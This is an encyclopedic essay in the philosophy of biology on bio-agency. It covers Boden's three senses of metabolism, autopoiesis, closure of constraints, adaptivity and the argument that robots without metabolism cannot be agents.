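# Bio-agency: whether agency requires metabolism and whether robots can be agents

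## Agents, robots and three meanings of metabolism

Bio-agency is a view in the philosophy of biology about what makes something an agent, meaning a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. Consider a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and tumbles and sets off in another direction when it is heading down the sugar gradient. Compare it with a robot that crosses a laboratory floor until its battery runs low, then drives to its charger. An onlooker could say of either that it was short of energy and went to get some. Philosophers who defend bio-agency think that the bacterium is an agent, and some of them think that the robot is not and could not be. Their reason is that the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild its own body, while the robot uses electricity to run a body that engineers built. It is far from obvious that this difference should matter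 to agency, as opposed to life, and much of the argument depends on what "metabolism" means, since the word has at least three meanings.

### Beliefs, desires and simpler agents

Most philosophers of action would have started with intention rather than with either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard account to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this account, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". A stumble is not an action, because it is intentional under no description.

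Davidson added a theory of intentional action, on which the agent's mental states both cause the action and make sense of it from her point of view. She wanted to see the room and believed that the switch would light it. (Many later writers add intentions, as a further kind of state that does not reduce to beliefs and desires.) The mental states must also cause the movement in the right way, which has proved very hard to spell out. Davidson's own example is a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hands slacken. His intention causes the movement he had in mind, but he does not perform the action of loosening his grip.

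This is a demanding requirement, because beliefs and desires are usually understood to represent things, and an agent must be able to combine what they represent in reasoning. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could do this, which rules out the bacterium and every non-human animal. Whether the robot qualifies depends on what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour successfully, and nothing obvious prevents the robot from passing that test. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that actually represent the world, and it is much less clear that a robot has any.

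A theory built around human action explains little about simpler cases, as Pacherie (2026) also points out in *Agency*. Philosophers of biology therefore tend to start with those cases. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a minimal notion: an agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They thought that bacteria qualify, even without mentally representing the goal. This notion need not conflict with Davidson's theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, can be read as covering only intentional agency, leaving room for more basic kinds. Oddly, the minimal notion still excludes robots, although it requires far less mental sophistication than Davidson's theory, because Barandiaran and his colleagues also required metabolic self-maintenance.

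Some biologists and philosophers would prefer to do without the concept of agency. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne dismiss the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain agency. They consider it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The claim they dismiss is stronger than the claim that bacteria act, and someone could give it up and still want to know whether the bacterium and the robot differ.

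### Why roboticists spoke of autonomous agents

Roboticists reached a broad notion of agency by a different route. Traditional artificial intelligence treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, and robots built this way coped badly with a changing world. Rodney Brooks suspected that focusing on symbolic reasoning was like trying to understand flight by looking at a Boeing 747 and noticing the seats, food and films but missing lift and thrust, a comparison Hooker retells in *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*. From the late 1980s Brooks took insects as his model instead, and built robots controlled by competing layers of simple interactions, with no explicit symbols. These robots soon made progress on navigating changing surroundings. Randall Beer modelled controllers on the nervous systems of insects. Such work grew into the field of embodied robotics, which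 studies robots whose behaviour comes from continuous physical interaction between body, controller and surroundings.

Robot makers called their machines "autonomous agents" but meant several things by the term. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) collected the definitions in *Autonomy*. For Brooks, an autonomous robot was one without a tether, carrying its own power and computing on board. Rolf Pfeifer required it to work without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Beer more broadly defined an autonomous agent as any embodied system designed to satisfy "internal or external goals by its own actions" over a long interaction with its environment. Because the goals can be external, his definition includes a robot whose goals all come from its designer. Beer accepted that it covered every animal and every autonomous robot, and Stan Franklin was prepared to count even a thermostat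 as an autonomous agent.

Froese and colleagues object, fairly, that machines meet such requirements almost trivially, and that the talk of goals is mostly loose metaphor. They distinguish two properties that are both called autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable and flexible interaction with an environment, and a system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is and where it begins and ends. Constitutive autonomy belongs to a system that makes itself into a distinct thing. Organisms have both. The robots of Brooks and Beer have only behavioural autonomy, and Hooker, who reserves the word for self-regenerating systems, wrote that no robot of the time was truly autonomous in the biological sense, whatever its label. The roboticists were therefore not making a mistake about biology in calling their robots autonomous, but their choice of word doesn't settle whether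 robots can be agents.

### Three senses of metabolism

Metabolism is the usual name for what organisms have and robots lack. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden analysed the term when some researchers in artificial life, or A-Life, believed that they could create living things inside a computer. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) examined whether such "strong A-Life" was possible; a shorter version of her report appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1999. Her answer depends on which of three senses of metabolism is meant.

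| Sense | What it requires | Virtual creature | Grey Walter's tortoise | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Depending on energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Having one's own energy supply to spend on behaviour | Simulated only | Yes | Yes |
| Third | Using energy and matter to build and maintain one's own body | Simulated at best | No | Yes |

In the first sense, metabolism means depending on energy to exist or persist. Virtual creatures metabolise in this sense. Tom Ray populated a computer world called Tierra with self-copying strings of code that competed for memory and evolved. Some strings lost their copying instructions and survived as parasites on the code of others. Ray regarded a later, networked version of Tierra as an experiment in creating new forms of life. If life requires only dependence on energy, his view is defensible, because cutting power to the computers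 would destroy everything in that world. The first sense excludes little except life with no physical basis. Boden says that a volcano does not metabolise, but she grants that an active volcano would not exist without its huge flow of energy, so a lack of energy-dependence can hardly be her reason for excluding it.

In the second sense, a creature has its own limited supply of energy, which it receives or collects and then spends on its behaviour. If the supply runs out and the creature cannot replace it, the activity stops and the creature dies. This sense excludes volcanoes, which do not collect, store or spend energy except by a weak metaphor. Many A-Life programs simulate such a supply. A simulated animal's energy level rises when it eats or rests and falls when it fights or mates. In some programs each drive has its own allowance, so an animal may have energy left for mating but none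 for fighting. The real energy, however, comes from the wall socket or a battery, so Boden denies that the simulated animals metabolise in the second sense.

Grey Walter's "tortoises" metabolise in the second sense. Elmer and Elsie, which he described in 1950 and 1951, were simple electric robots that moved around the floor and occasionally stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. They had real energy supplies and used them up in real movement. Boden accepts that if the second sense were the right test of life, robots broadly like these could count as alive. The robot on its way to the charger works in a similar way, so it too metabolises in the second sense.

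Boden does not think it is the right test, because it takes the creature's body for granted. How living bodies form and last until death is one of the main puzzles in biology. Metabolism in the third sense, which is what biologists normally mean, is the use of energy and matter to build and maintain the body as well as to power behaviour. A cell makes its own molecules, including those of the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Its structure constantly tends towards disorder, so it has to keep exchanging energy with those surroundings. Because food is not always available, a cell that can store energy does much better than one that cannot. Storage requires further chemistry. The cell converts incoming energy into a form that can drive many different processes, such as the molecule ATP, and it builds up reserves, breaks them down when it needs them, and disposes of the waste.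 Boden therefore expects anything that metabolises in this sense to have a complex, interlocking biochemistry. The idea is close to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, though she does not treat the two as the same.

Boden applies the third sense strictly in some cases and generously in others. An artificial hand may obey its wearer and come to feel like part of the body, but it is not alive, because metabolism neither built it nor maintains it. A frozen spore need not be dead, even if its chemistry has stopped completely, provided that it could start again. The most elaborate virtual creatures she considers are the "norns" of the 1996 computer game *Creatures*. Each norn has a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons and a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, from which the designers built models of glucose metabolism, toxins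 and antibodies. Boden objects that the game contains no actual glucose, so the simulated metabolism, however detailed, does not build or maintain a body.

### From life to agency

Boden therefore concludes that the robots of her day were not alive, because they did not make or maintain themselves and so lacked metabolism in the third sense. She accepts that they reacted directly to their surroundings and consumed real energy, and she calls them autonomous "in a significant sense", especially where their designs had evolved automatically over thousands of generations. But she denies that they had bodies, because she uses "body" to mean something that an autonomous metabolism creates and maintains. Roboticists who speak of embodied robots use the term more loosely.

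Boden limits her verdict to robots "as currently envisaged". A future artefact might regulate and maintain itself through an unfamiliar biochemistry, and she thinks it could well deserve to be called alive. It might not even need carbon, although carbon may be the only element that forms a wide enough range of stable, complex molecules. She also cites Eric Drexler's argument that any alien biochemistry would have to share some features with ours, such as molecules that spread by diffusion and recognise one another by shape. Her objection to robots is therefore not that they are artificial. However, she saw nothing in the A-Life of the 1990s that pointed towards such creatures.

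Biologists have been willing to revise the list of things that life requires, but Boden argues that metabolism should stay on it. She says that advances in biology and biochemistry have strengthened the case for it, and that the only motive for dropping it is a prior conviction that life is a purely abstract form of organisation, which is the point in dispute. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about life, but it does not show that robots cannot be agents. That conclusion also requires the premise that only living things can be agents, which Boden does not supply. Some of her remarks even suggest otherwise, since she insists that the norns literally learn, although they only "eat" in inverted commas, and she rejects Maturana and Varela's view that all living is a kind of cognition. Life also does not guarantee agency at every moment, because the frozen spore does nothing even though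 it is alive on her account.

The name "bio-agency" goes back to Joshua Skewes and Cliff Hooker's 2009 article *Bio-agency and the problem of action*. Hooker had already described the single cell as the most elementary agent, with stronger forms of agency developing gradually in more complex organisms. Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, uses the name for a wider approach, which treats agency as adaptive behaviour that arises from an organism's biological autonomy and is governed by the organism's own norms. Biological autonomy is the organisation of a system that produces and maintains its own parts and some of the conditions it needs to exist. The reference to norms explains much of the approach's appeal. Calling something an agent implies that it has goals and can fail at them, and Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, observes that anyone who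 wants to use the concept in science must find a natural basis for those implications. A self-maintaining system looks like a promising place to find one because it can fail by its own standard, as a bacterium does when it runs out of sugar and dies.

Defenders of bio-agency hold that agency needs norms that come from the system's own organisation. Some conclude that embodied robots cannot be agents because they do not metabolise in the third sense. Meincke replies that these defenders infer a limit on what agency could be from the agency of the organisms we know, without the evidence or conceptual argument to justify it.

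## How biological autonomy is said to produce agency

Defenders of bio-agency want to show that an organism has norms of its own without adding anything to ordinary physics and chemistry. They start from things that nobody takes for agents, such as whirlpools and candle flames, and ask what more a system would need before it could succeed or fail by its own standard. The idea that organisms have purposes of their own goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described a living thing as a "natural purpose", a whole that is both cause and effect of itself. As Weber and Varela recount in *Life after Kant* (2002), he doubted that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone. But he also thought that purpose was something human judgement brings to organisms, and that nobody could know what lay behind it. Weber and Varela believe that biology has since supplied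 the account Kant lacked of how matter organises itself into an individual, and that the purposes of organisms can now count as real.

### Order that lasts only while energy flows

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, class living things with whirlpools and hurricanes as dissipative structures, which are large-scale patterns that exist only while matter and energy flow through them. A whirlpool vanishes when the water stops moving, whereas a crystal, once formed, needs no such flow to persist. Each dissipative structure helps to hold together the small parts that make it up. In a candle flame, for example, heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, the vapour burns, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. The flame therefore helps to produce the conditions under which it burns. Barandiaran and Moreno regard this circularity as the most basic form of identity that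 a system can create for itself.

A candle flame helps maintain itself, but nothing in it changes to deal with a shortage when the wax is about to run out. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that richer kinds of self-maintenance need chemistry, because molecules differ in shape and reactivity and so can affect some reactions without affecting others. In their account of the origin of life, a fundamental step came when networks of reactions began to build a membrane that lets some substances through and blocks others. Such a network controls some of the conditions it needs to continue, and they call this kind of system autonomous.

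### The self-producing cell

Maturana and Varela had already called systems that make themselves "autopoietic". They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network, and they also make it a distinct thing in space, with a boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes speed up the reactions that make lipids, the lipids form a membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue.

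Barandiaran and Moreno's idea of autonomy is very similar to autopoiesis, but they think Maturana and Varela's definition leaves out too much physics. If a cell is simply a closed network of production, its environment matters only as a source of disturbances that the network has to withstand. A real cell also gets its food from its environment, which is why Barandiaran and Moreno call it thermodynamically "hungry".

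They therefore distinguish two kinds of process in an autonomous system. Constructive processes are the reactions that continually produce its parts. Interactive processes take place across the system's boundary, where those parts channel matter and energy in ways that keep the system going. In active transport, for example, a cell uses energy to move substances through its membrane. The cell can't have the constructive processes without the interactive ones, so dealing with an environment is part of being a cell, and this is where the theory of life first starts to resemble a theory of agency.

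### Constraints that maintain one another

Circular causes are common in nature, and most have nothing to do with life. In the water cycle, for example, water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns through rivers, and each stage helps cause the next. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis never made clear what distinguishes a cell from such a cycle. Their answer depends on separating the processes in an organism from the structures that channel them, which they call constraints.

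They define a constraint relative to a process and a timescale. Take a process in which A becomes B. A structure C is a constraint on that process, at timescale τ, if and only if two things are true:

- At timescale τ, the process turns out differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
- At the same timescale, the features of C that make this difference stay unchanged through the process.

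Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. The vessels change over weeks and months, but they keep their shape while oxygen travels from the lungs. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to another molecule, returns to its original form by the end of the reaction, and decays only over a longer period.

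The same thing can be a constraint on one process and not on another. A reaction that gets its energy from the molecule ATP uses the ATP up, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But ATP is unchanged over the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to the reaction, so Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on that transfer. They also say that a constraint supplies no matter or energy to the process. They argue that this is true even of the heart, which seems to be a counterexample because it pushes the blood. On their account, the energy comes from chemicals that the heart's cells consume, while the heart's architecture directs that energy into the movement of blood and is still there after the beat.

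Most constraints in physics are not produced or maintained by the processes they channel. A ball rolling down a slope, for example, does not build or repair the slope. In an organism, constraints wear out, and other constraints help to replace them. Constraint C1 depends on constraint C2 if C2 constrains a process that produces the features C1 needs to act as a constraint. The dependence is direct if no later process comes between C2's contribution and the finished feature. A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two sets that are each closed, since otherwise two unconnected organisms would count as one system.

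Montévil and Mossio illustrate dependence with the production of an enzyme. Adding some standard cell biology extends their example to a small closed set in a bacterium.

| Structure | What it constrains | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Many reactions, including those that copy genes into RNA and those that make membrane lipids | Ribosomes and messenger RNA; the membrane |
| Messenger RNA | The order in which amino acids join to form a protein | Enzymes that copy genes into RNA; the membrane |
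| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into a protein | Enzymes that make their RNA; older ribosomes, which make their proteins; the membrane |
| Membrane | The passage of substances into and out of the cell | Enzymes that make its lipids |

The membrane appears in the last column for each of the other structures because it keeps in the raw materials for making them. If an antibiotic disables the ribosomes, the cell's existing enzymes keep working for a while, but they gradually break down and the cell cannot replace them. The cell then makes less RNA and fewer lipids, the membrane deteriorates, and the raw materials leak away. The example leaves out a lot, including DNA, which is also a constraint because a cell can copy its genes without using them up. Sugar and amino acids are not constraints, because the cell consumes them. A cell can therefore have closure of constraints and still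 be open to a constant flow of matter and energy.

This definition of closure excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but according to Montévil and Mossio none of them acts as a constraint on the others. The ground and the sun shape the whole cycle from outside. A riverbed is a harder case because it steers the river that cuts it. But it is a single constraint, and closure requires several that maintain one another.

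Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, similarly contrasts a cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre matches supply to demand to hold the network at 400 kilovolts. It also runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But its copper wires and silicon transistors do not fall apart in a long power cut, and they work as before once the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane decay without the activity they make possible, a condition that philosophers in this tradition call precariousness. Nave thinks any definition of autonomy that mentions only processes depending on processes will miss precariousness, and so prefers closure of constraints.

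### From maintenance to norms

An engineer decides what temperature a thermostat should hold, and the thermostat would be the same device if she chose another. Barandiaran and Moreno think an autonomous system differs because the states it maintains are the ones that allow it to exist. They derive its norms from this in two steps. A process is functional if it contributes to the system's self-maintenance. It is normative if other processes presuppose it, meaning they can contribute to the system's maintenance only if it takes place.

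Active transport is their basic example. Pumps in the cell membrane keep certain substances inside the cell at particular concentrations. Some metabolic reactions run at the right rate only at those concentrations, and these reactions help sustain the network that produces the membrane. The pumping is functional because it helps keep the cell going. It is normative because the reactions could not help sustain the network without it. If the pumps slow down, they are malfunctioning, regardless of whether a biologist is observing the cell or what she wants from it. Similarly, an animal's lungs are supposed to take in oxygen because the rest of its body needs them to.

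Montévil and Mossio derive a similar view of function from closure. For them, a structure has a function if it constrains some process and belongs to a closed set of constraints. An enzyme in a test tube therefore has no function, although it may speed up the same reaction there as in a cell. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, extend the argument to purpose in general. They hold that any system with closure has purposes of its own, and they allow that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might have them too. The constraints in a closed set jointly determine whether the set continues to exist, and Mossio and Bich offer this self-determination as the natural basis of purposes, norms and functions.

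### Adaptivity

A system that could only persist or fall apart would have very crude norms, because everything compatible with survival would be equally good for it. Nothing in it would respond to the difference between thriving and nearly dying. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis by itself leaves an organism in this position. An autopoietic system may happen to withstand a disturbance, but it need not be able to detect that its condition is getting worse.

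Barandiaran and Moreno explain the missing capacity in terms taken from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A system's "essential variables" are quantities, such as the concentration of a nutrient, that must stay within a certain range for the system to survive. The limits of that range are its viability boundaries. In any system that needs a constant flow of energy, at least one essential variable drifts towards a boundary unless something counteracts it. Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, at least in some circumstances, to regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings when those states come close enough to a boundary. The system distinguishes changes that lead towards the boundary from changes that lead away from it, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones.

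To do this, Barandiaran and Moreno argue, a system needs a regulatory part that can vary somewhat independently of the processes it regulates. If the same reactions both built the cell and monitored it, nothing could switch the cell from one way of working to another. They use three bacterial examples to show what follows:

- *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside insects, in surroundings so uniform that it has lost most of its adaptive mechanisms. Barandiaran and Moreno consider it alive but not an agent.
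- When glucose is scarce and lactose plentiful, *Escherichia coli* switches on genes for digesting lactose. This is adaptive, but they do not call it agency, because the changes that keep the cell alive are mainly internal.
- *E. coli* also swims towards sugar, by comparing concentrations over time and changing how its flagella rotate. This is adaptive agency, since the cell deals with a shortage by changing its relation to its surroundings and then responds to the result.

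An organism can be an adaptive agent without moving. A plant that detects a fungus and secretes chemicals against it can qualify on the same grounds, because agency depends on a repeated cycle in which the organism affects its surroundings and adjusts to the effects. The examples also show that Barandiaran and Moreno do not consider being alive enough for agency.

### Three conditions for agency

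In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde first define a minimal agent by three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They consider these conditions jointly sufficient for minimal agency, and then look for an organisation that could produce all three.

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a pen as one "workplace" system, but only because the grouping suits her. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must distinguish themselves. A bacterium does so by producing and repairing its own parts, including its membrane.

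Interactional asymmetry means that the agent, and not only its surroundings, is a source of what happens between them. This condition is surprisingly difficult to state. One might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird travels mostly on the energy of the wind and still seems to be doing something. Nor is it enough to measure statistically whether changes in the agent tend to come before changes in the environment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically for only a split second, and after that gravity and air dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that an agent modulates the interaction, meaning that it changes some of the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. They write this as follows:

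dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. The asymmetry comes from the equation for p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q. During a period T, the agent's state changes p. A few muscle movements take the diver from solid ground into free fall, and a slight movement of the bird's wing alters where the wind will carry it. The agent need not do this all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their account of modulation is incomplete, but it fits the case of the bird well. It also distinguishes a bacterium that steers by altering the rotation of its flagella from one that merely takes in water by osmosis.

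Normativity means that the agent regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own. Although the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, Barandiaran and colleagues do not count them as actions because she is not regulating them according to any norm of her own. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's own needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the normativity condition because its movements contribute to the metabolism that keeps it in existence, and they can also fail to contribute. Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind bacteria whose metabolism also influences how they steer, and experiments are needed to find out how many real bacteria are like this.

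The definition they build from these conditions is more abstract than the example. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. The organisation is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Nave's criticism applies here because the definition includes the processes but not the structures they rebuild.

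Metabolism is the main example of such a network, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not make it a requirement. They say that life is sufficient for agency when an organism must regulate its interactions to survive, but not necessary. The processes could instead be patterns of activity in a brain, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. Ordinary robots are still not agents on this account, because nothing they do sustains an identity of their own, but a robot that did sustain one would not need to metabolise to be an agent. Others in the same tradition, including Hooker and Moreno in work from 2000, tied autonomy more closely to biological organisation, and the argument against robot agency has to rely on that stricter view.

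### Does persistence provide a reason?

So far the theory describes what keeps a cell alive. A critic could accept all of it and still deny that a cell's pumps ought to work. Many things last only under certain conditions, and most of them, such as a puddle that dries up in warm weather, do not fail at anything when those conditions end.

On this theory, a cell differs from a puddle because the cell exists because of what its parts do, and the parts exist because the cell does, while a puddle does nothing to stay in existence. This also helps settle which states should count as goals. DiFrisco and Gawne point out in *Biological agency* that organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and also tend to stay near the ground. If a goal were simply a state that a system reliably reaches, both would be goals. Barandiaran and Moreno can rule out both, death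 most obviously, because they count a state as a goal of an autonomous system only if the system could not exist without it.

Adaptivity strengthens the reply. An adaptive cell detects that a variable is drifting towards a boundary and corrects the drift, so Barandiaran and Moreno say that the state is bad for the cell itself and not only in an observer's judgment. This seems to give the organism its own standard of success, but it is much less clear that it gives the organism a reason to act. A bacterium cannot consider whether it has such a reason, and even a patient who understands exactly what would prolong her life may see no reason to do it. Her case suggests that what keeps a body alive does not settle what anyone ought to do.

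Defenders of the theory disagree about how much to claim. Weber and Varela describe organisms as subjects with purposes and values. Barandiaran and colleagues attribute only norms or goals, terms they use interchangeably, to minimal agents, and reserve desires, intentions and plans for more complex ones. The derivation supports this more modest claim fairly well. The claim that a bacterium cares whether it lives needs a further premise about what caring is, which closure of constraints doesn't provide. Nave thinks that only organisms have their own existence as a goal, but she doesn't expect the argument to persuade anyone determined to reduce subjectivity to atoms.

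### Flames and hurricanes

If self-maintenance produces norms, a candle flame might have them too, because its rising current of hot gas helps keep it alight, much as a pump helps keep a cell alive. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that even closure of constraints is too easy to satisfy, and that many simple, plainly non-living systems would meet it.

Barandiaran and Moreno do not count flames and hurricanes as agents because these cannot do anything to compensate for new conditions. A flame in a draught may survive, but only because its structure can tolerate some disturbance. It has no separate part that detects the danger and changes how the flame burns. Flames therefore lack adaptivity, and they do not modulate their interaction with the air as a gliding bird does. This is a good reason to deny that they are agents.

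Whether self-organising physical systems such as flames have norms is less settled. Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but they acknowledge a continuing controversy over whether such systems achieve some simpler form of self-determination. A defender of the theory could grant that a flame has a minimal norm of staying alight and still say that it never acts on that norm. This would be odd but would not damage the theory, because its argument for agency already requires more than a norm. However, excluding flames from agency then depends mostly on their lack of regulation, and engineers can build regulation into machines. To exclude a machine that regulates itself, the theory has to rely on the claim that the machine's norms are not its own.

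### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

Much of what organisms do is bad for them. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, which mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding. They die soon afterwards, but males that experimenters have kept from mating live longer. If an animal's norms come from its self-maintenance, mating looks like a malfunction. DiFrisco and Gawne think the only workable way to decide whether the behaviour is adaptive is to count offspring, which makes natural selection the source of the goal.

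*Defining Agency* allows one reply. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent's regulation help maintain some of the processes that constitute it, so an animal can act as an agent while damaging itself overall. But this helps only if mating sustains some process in the male, and it does not explain why reproduction in particular should count as a success.

Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed a more ambitious answer in 2011. They extend the self-maintaining organisation across generations to include both parent and offspring, so reproduction can kill the parent and still maintain the larger organisation. The norm then no longer belongs straightforwardly to the individual, because the male marsupial's actions are judged by whether they maintain a series of marsupials. If an individual can count as an agent while serving a larger system's norm, defenders need to explain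 why serving a designer's norm is so different. They can say that the male is a product and a part of the lineage, in a way that a machine is not part of its designer, but this is a weaker claim than that his norms come from his own body.

People who die for a cause raise the problem in another form, since they may leave no offspring. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that sustain psychological or cultural forms of life as well as bodies. A soldier might give up his life to remain loyal, and so follow a norm that belongs to his social identity. This explains the soldier more naturally than metabolism does. It also weakens the case that metabolism is the source of every norm, because the soldier follows a norm that conflicts with his body's needs.

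### Whether calling an organism an agent explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly object that biologists gain nothing from the concept. Suppose someone explains wound healing by saying that the organism has the goal of healing. Nobody can measure this goal or remove it to see whether the wound still heals, and it does not predict when healing will go wrong. Researchers learn more by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth, while natural selection explains why those mechanisms tend to favour survival. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole causes its own behaviour, because an experimenter can alter a protein or the temperature of a cell but cannot alter the whole cell while leaving its parts alone.

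DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that biological agency is really a psychological idea. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne think this shows how readily humans see intentions where there are none.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that they have made a category error. He argues that agency is something for biologists to explain, not an explanation that competes with mechanisms or natural selection. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis on the grounds that light absorption and electron transfer already account for everything that happens in a leaf. Natural selection gives organisms goals just as it gives them hands, but knowing this doesn't tell biologists how either works. Nor can they predict whether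 a particular fox will chase a hare from the fact that foxes have adapted to do so, since the fox may be well fed or busy with its young. Ball thinks that a theory of agency should explain how an organism combines its circumstances, its internal state and its competing goals. He also interprets the film differently, arguing that the viewers did detect agency, but that it was the agency of Heider and Simmel, who had designed the movements to tell a story.

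Ball agrees that some advocates of agency have claimed too much, and his defence of agency fits the theory of biological autonomy better than it fits their views. The theory derives agency from chemical and physical organisation, so it does not require a gap in mechanistic explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that writers such as Moreno and Mossio define agency by cellular phenomena that science can explain, and infer that such work does not need the notion of agency. Their inference has some force. Fulda proposes that in a naturalistic account, agency must have a place among causes and explanations must be unable to do without it. Closure of constraints largely meets the first requirement, but biologists can explain how a bacterium swims without calling it an agent.

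DiFrisco and Gawne, however, underestimate how well the concept draws distinctions. They argue that anyone who treats the lactose switch in *E. coli* as a choice must say the same of convection patterns in a heated liquid, which can also shift between several stable states. Barandiaran and Moreno would not count either as agency. The lactose switch works mainly inside the cell, and a convection pattern has no regulatory part that detects and counteracts a threat to the pattern's existence. Barandiaran and colleagues also require an investigation of the organisation that produces the behaviour, rather than relying on how the behaviour looks to an observer, which is what misleads people about the triangles. Ball's general theory of agency is still mostly a proposal, and biologists may never find the concept useful in an experiment on wounds. But whether a robot could be an agent is a question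 of classification, and a definition with clear conditions helps answer it even if the definition explains nothing further about the systems that meet it.

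## The argument that robots cannot be agents without metabolism

The robot that drives to its charger regulates itself, as a candle flame cannot. Defenders of bio-agency who deny that it is an agent therefore argue that its norms are someone else's. They rarely set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts according to goals or norms of its own.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it produces and maintains itself as a distinct individual.
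3. A system produces and maintains itself in this way only if it metabolises in Boden's third sense, using energy and matter to build and maintain its own body.
4. Robots do not metabolise in the third sense.
5. Therefore, robots are not agents.

Almost everyone in this tradition accepts premise 1, including Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, defend premise 2 at length. They argue that a system's purposes are its own only if it generates its own identity under conditions that tend to destroy it. They do not assert premise 3, because they treat metabolism as one chemical form of a more general organisation and leave open whether there are others. Hans Jonas, a philosopher they draw on, comes closer to asserting it, since he took metabolism to be the source of all intrinsic value. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy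 of Embodiment*, accept a version of premise 3, saying that any genuine agent is "biologically embodied". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reject premise 3 because they think patterns of brain activity or social habits might also sustain themselves. Boden supplies premise 4 for the robots of her day, and it still holds for ordinary robots with motors and batteries.

### Present robots and possible robots

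The argument can support a modest conclusion or a strong one. The modest conclusion is that no existing robot is an agent. This follows from premises 1 and 2 and the observation that existing robots do not produce and maintain themselves, so it doesn't need premise 3. The strong conclusion is that no robot without metabolism could be an agent. This requires premises 2 and 3 to hold for every possible system, including kinds nobody has built or imagined. Even the strong conclusion allows for artificial agents, since engineers might one day make a robot that metabolises.

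Many writers who appear to oppose robot agency defend only the modest conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny genuine agency to current AI systems because these systems work within pre-programmed objectives. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) say that no artificial system so far is alive. But they think that if people did produce a truly autonomous system, its being alive would matter more than its being artificial.

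Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, had already separated the question of whether anyone can build an organisation similar to that of a living thing from the question of whether agency could rest on different organising principles. Someone who holds the strong conclusion must answer no to the second question but can still be optimistic about the first. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, also distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one.

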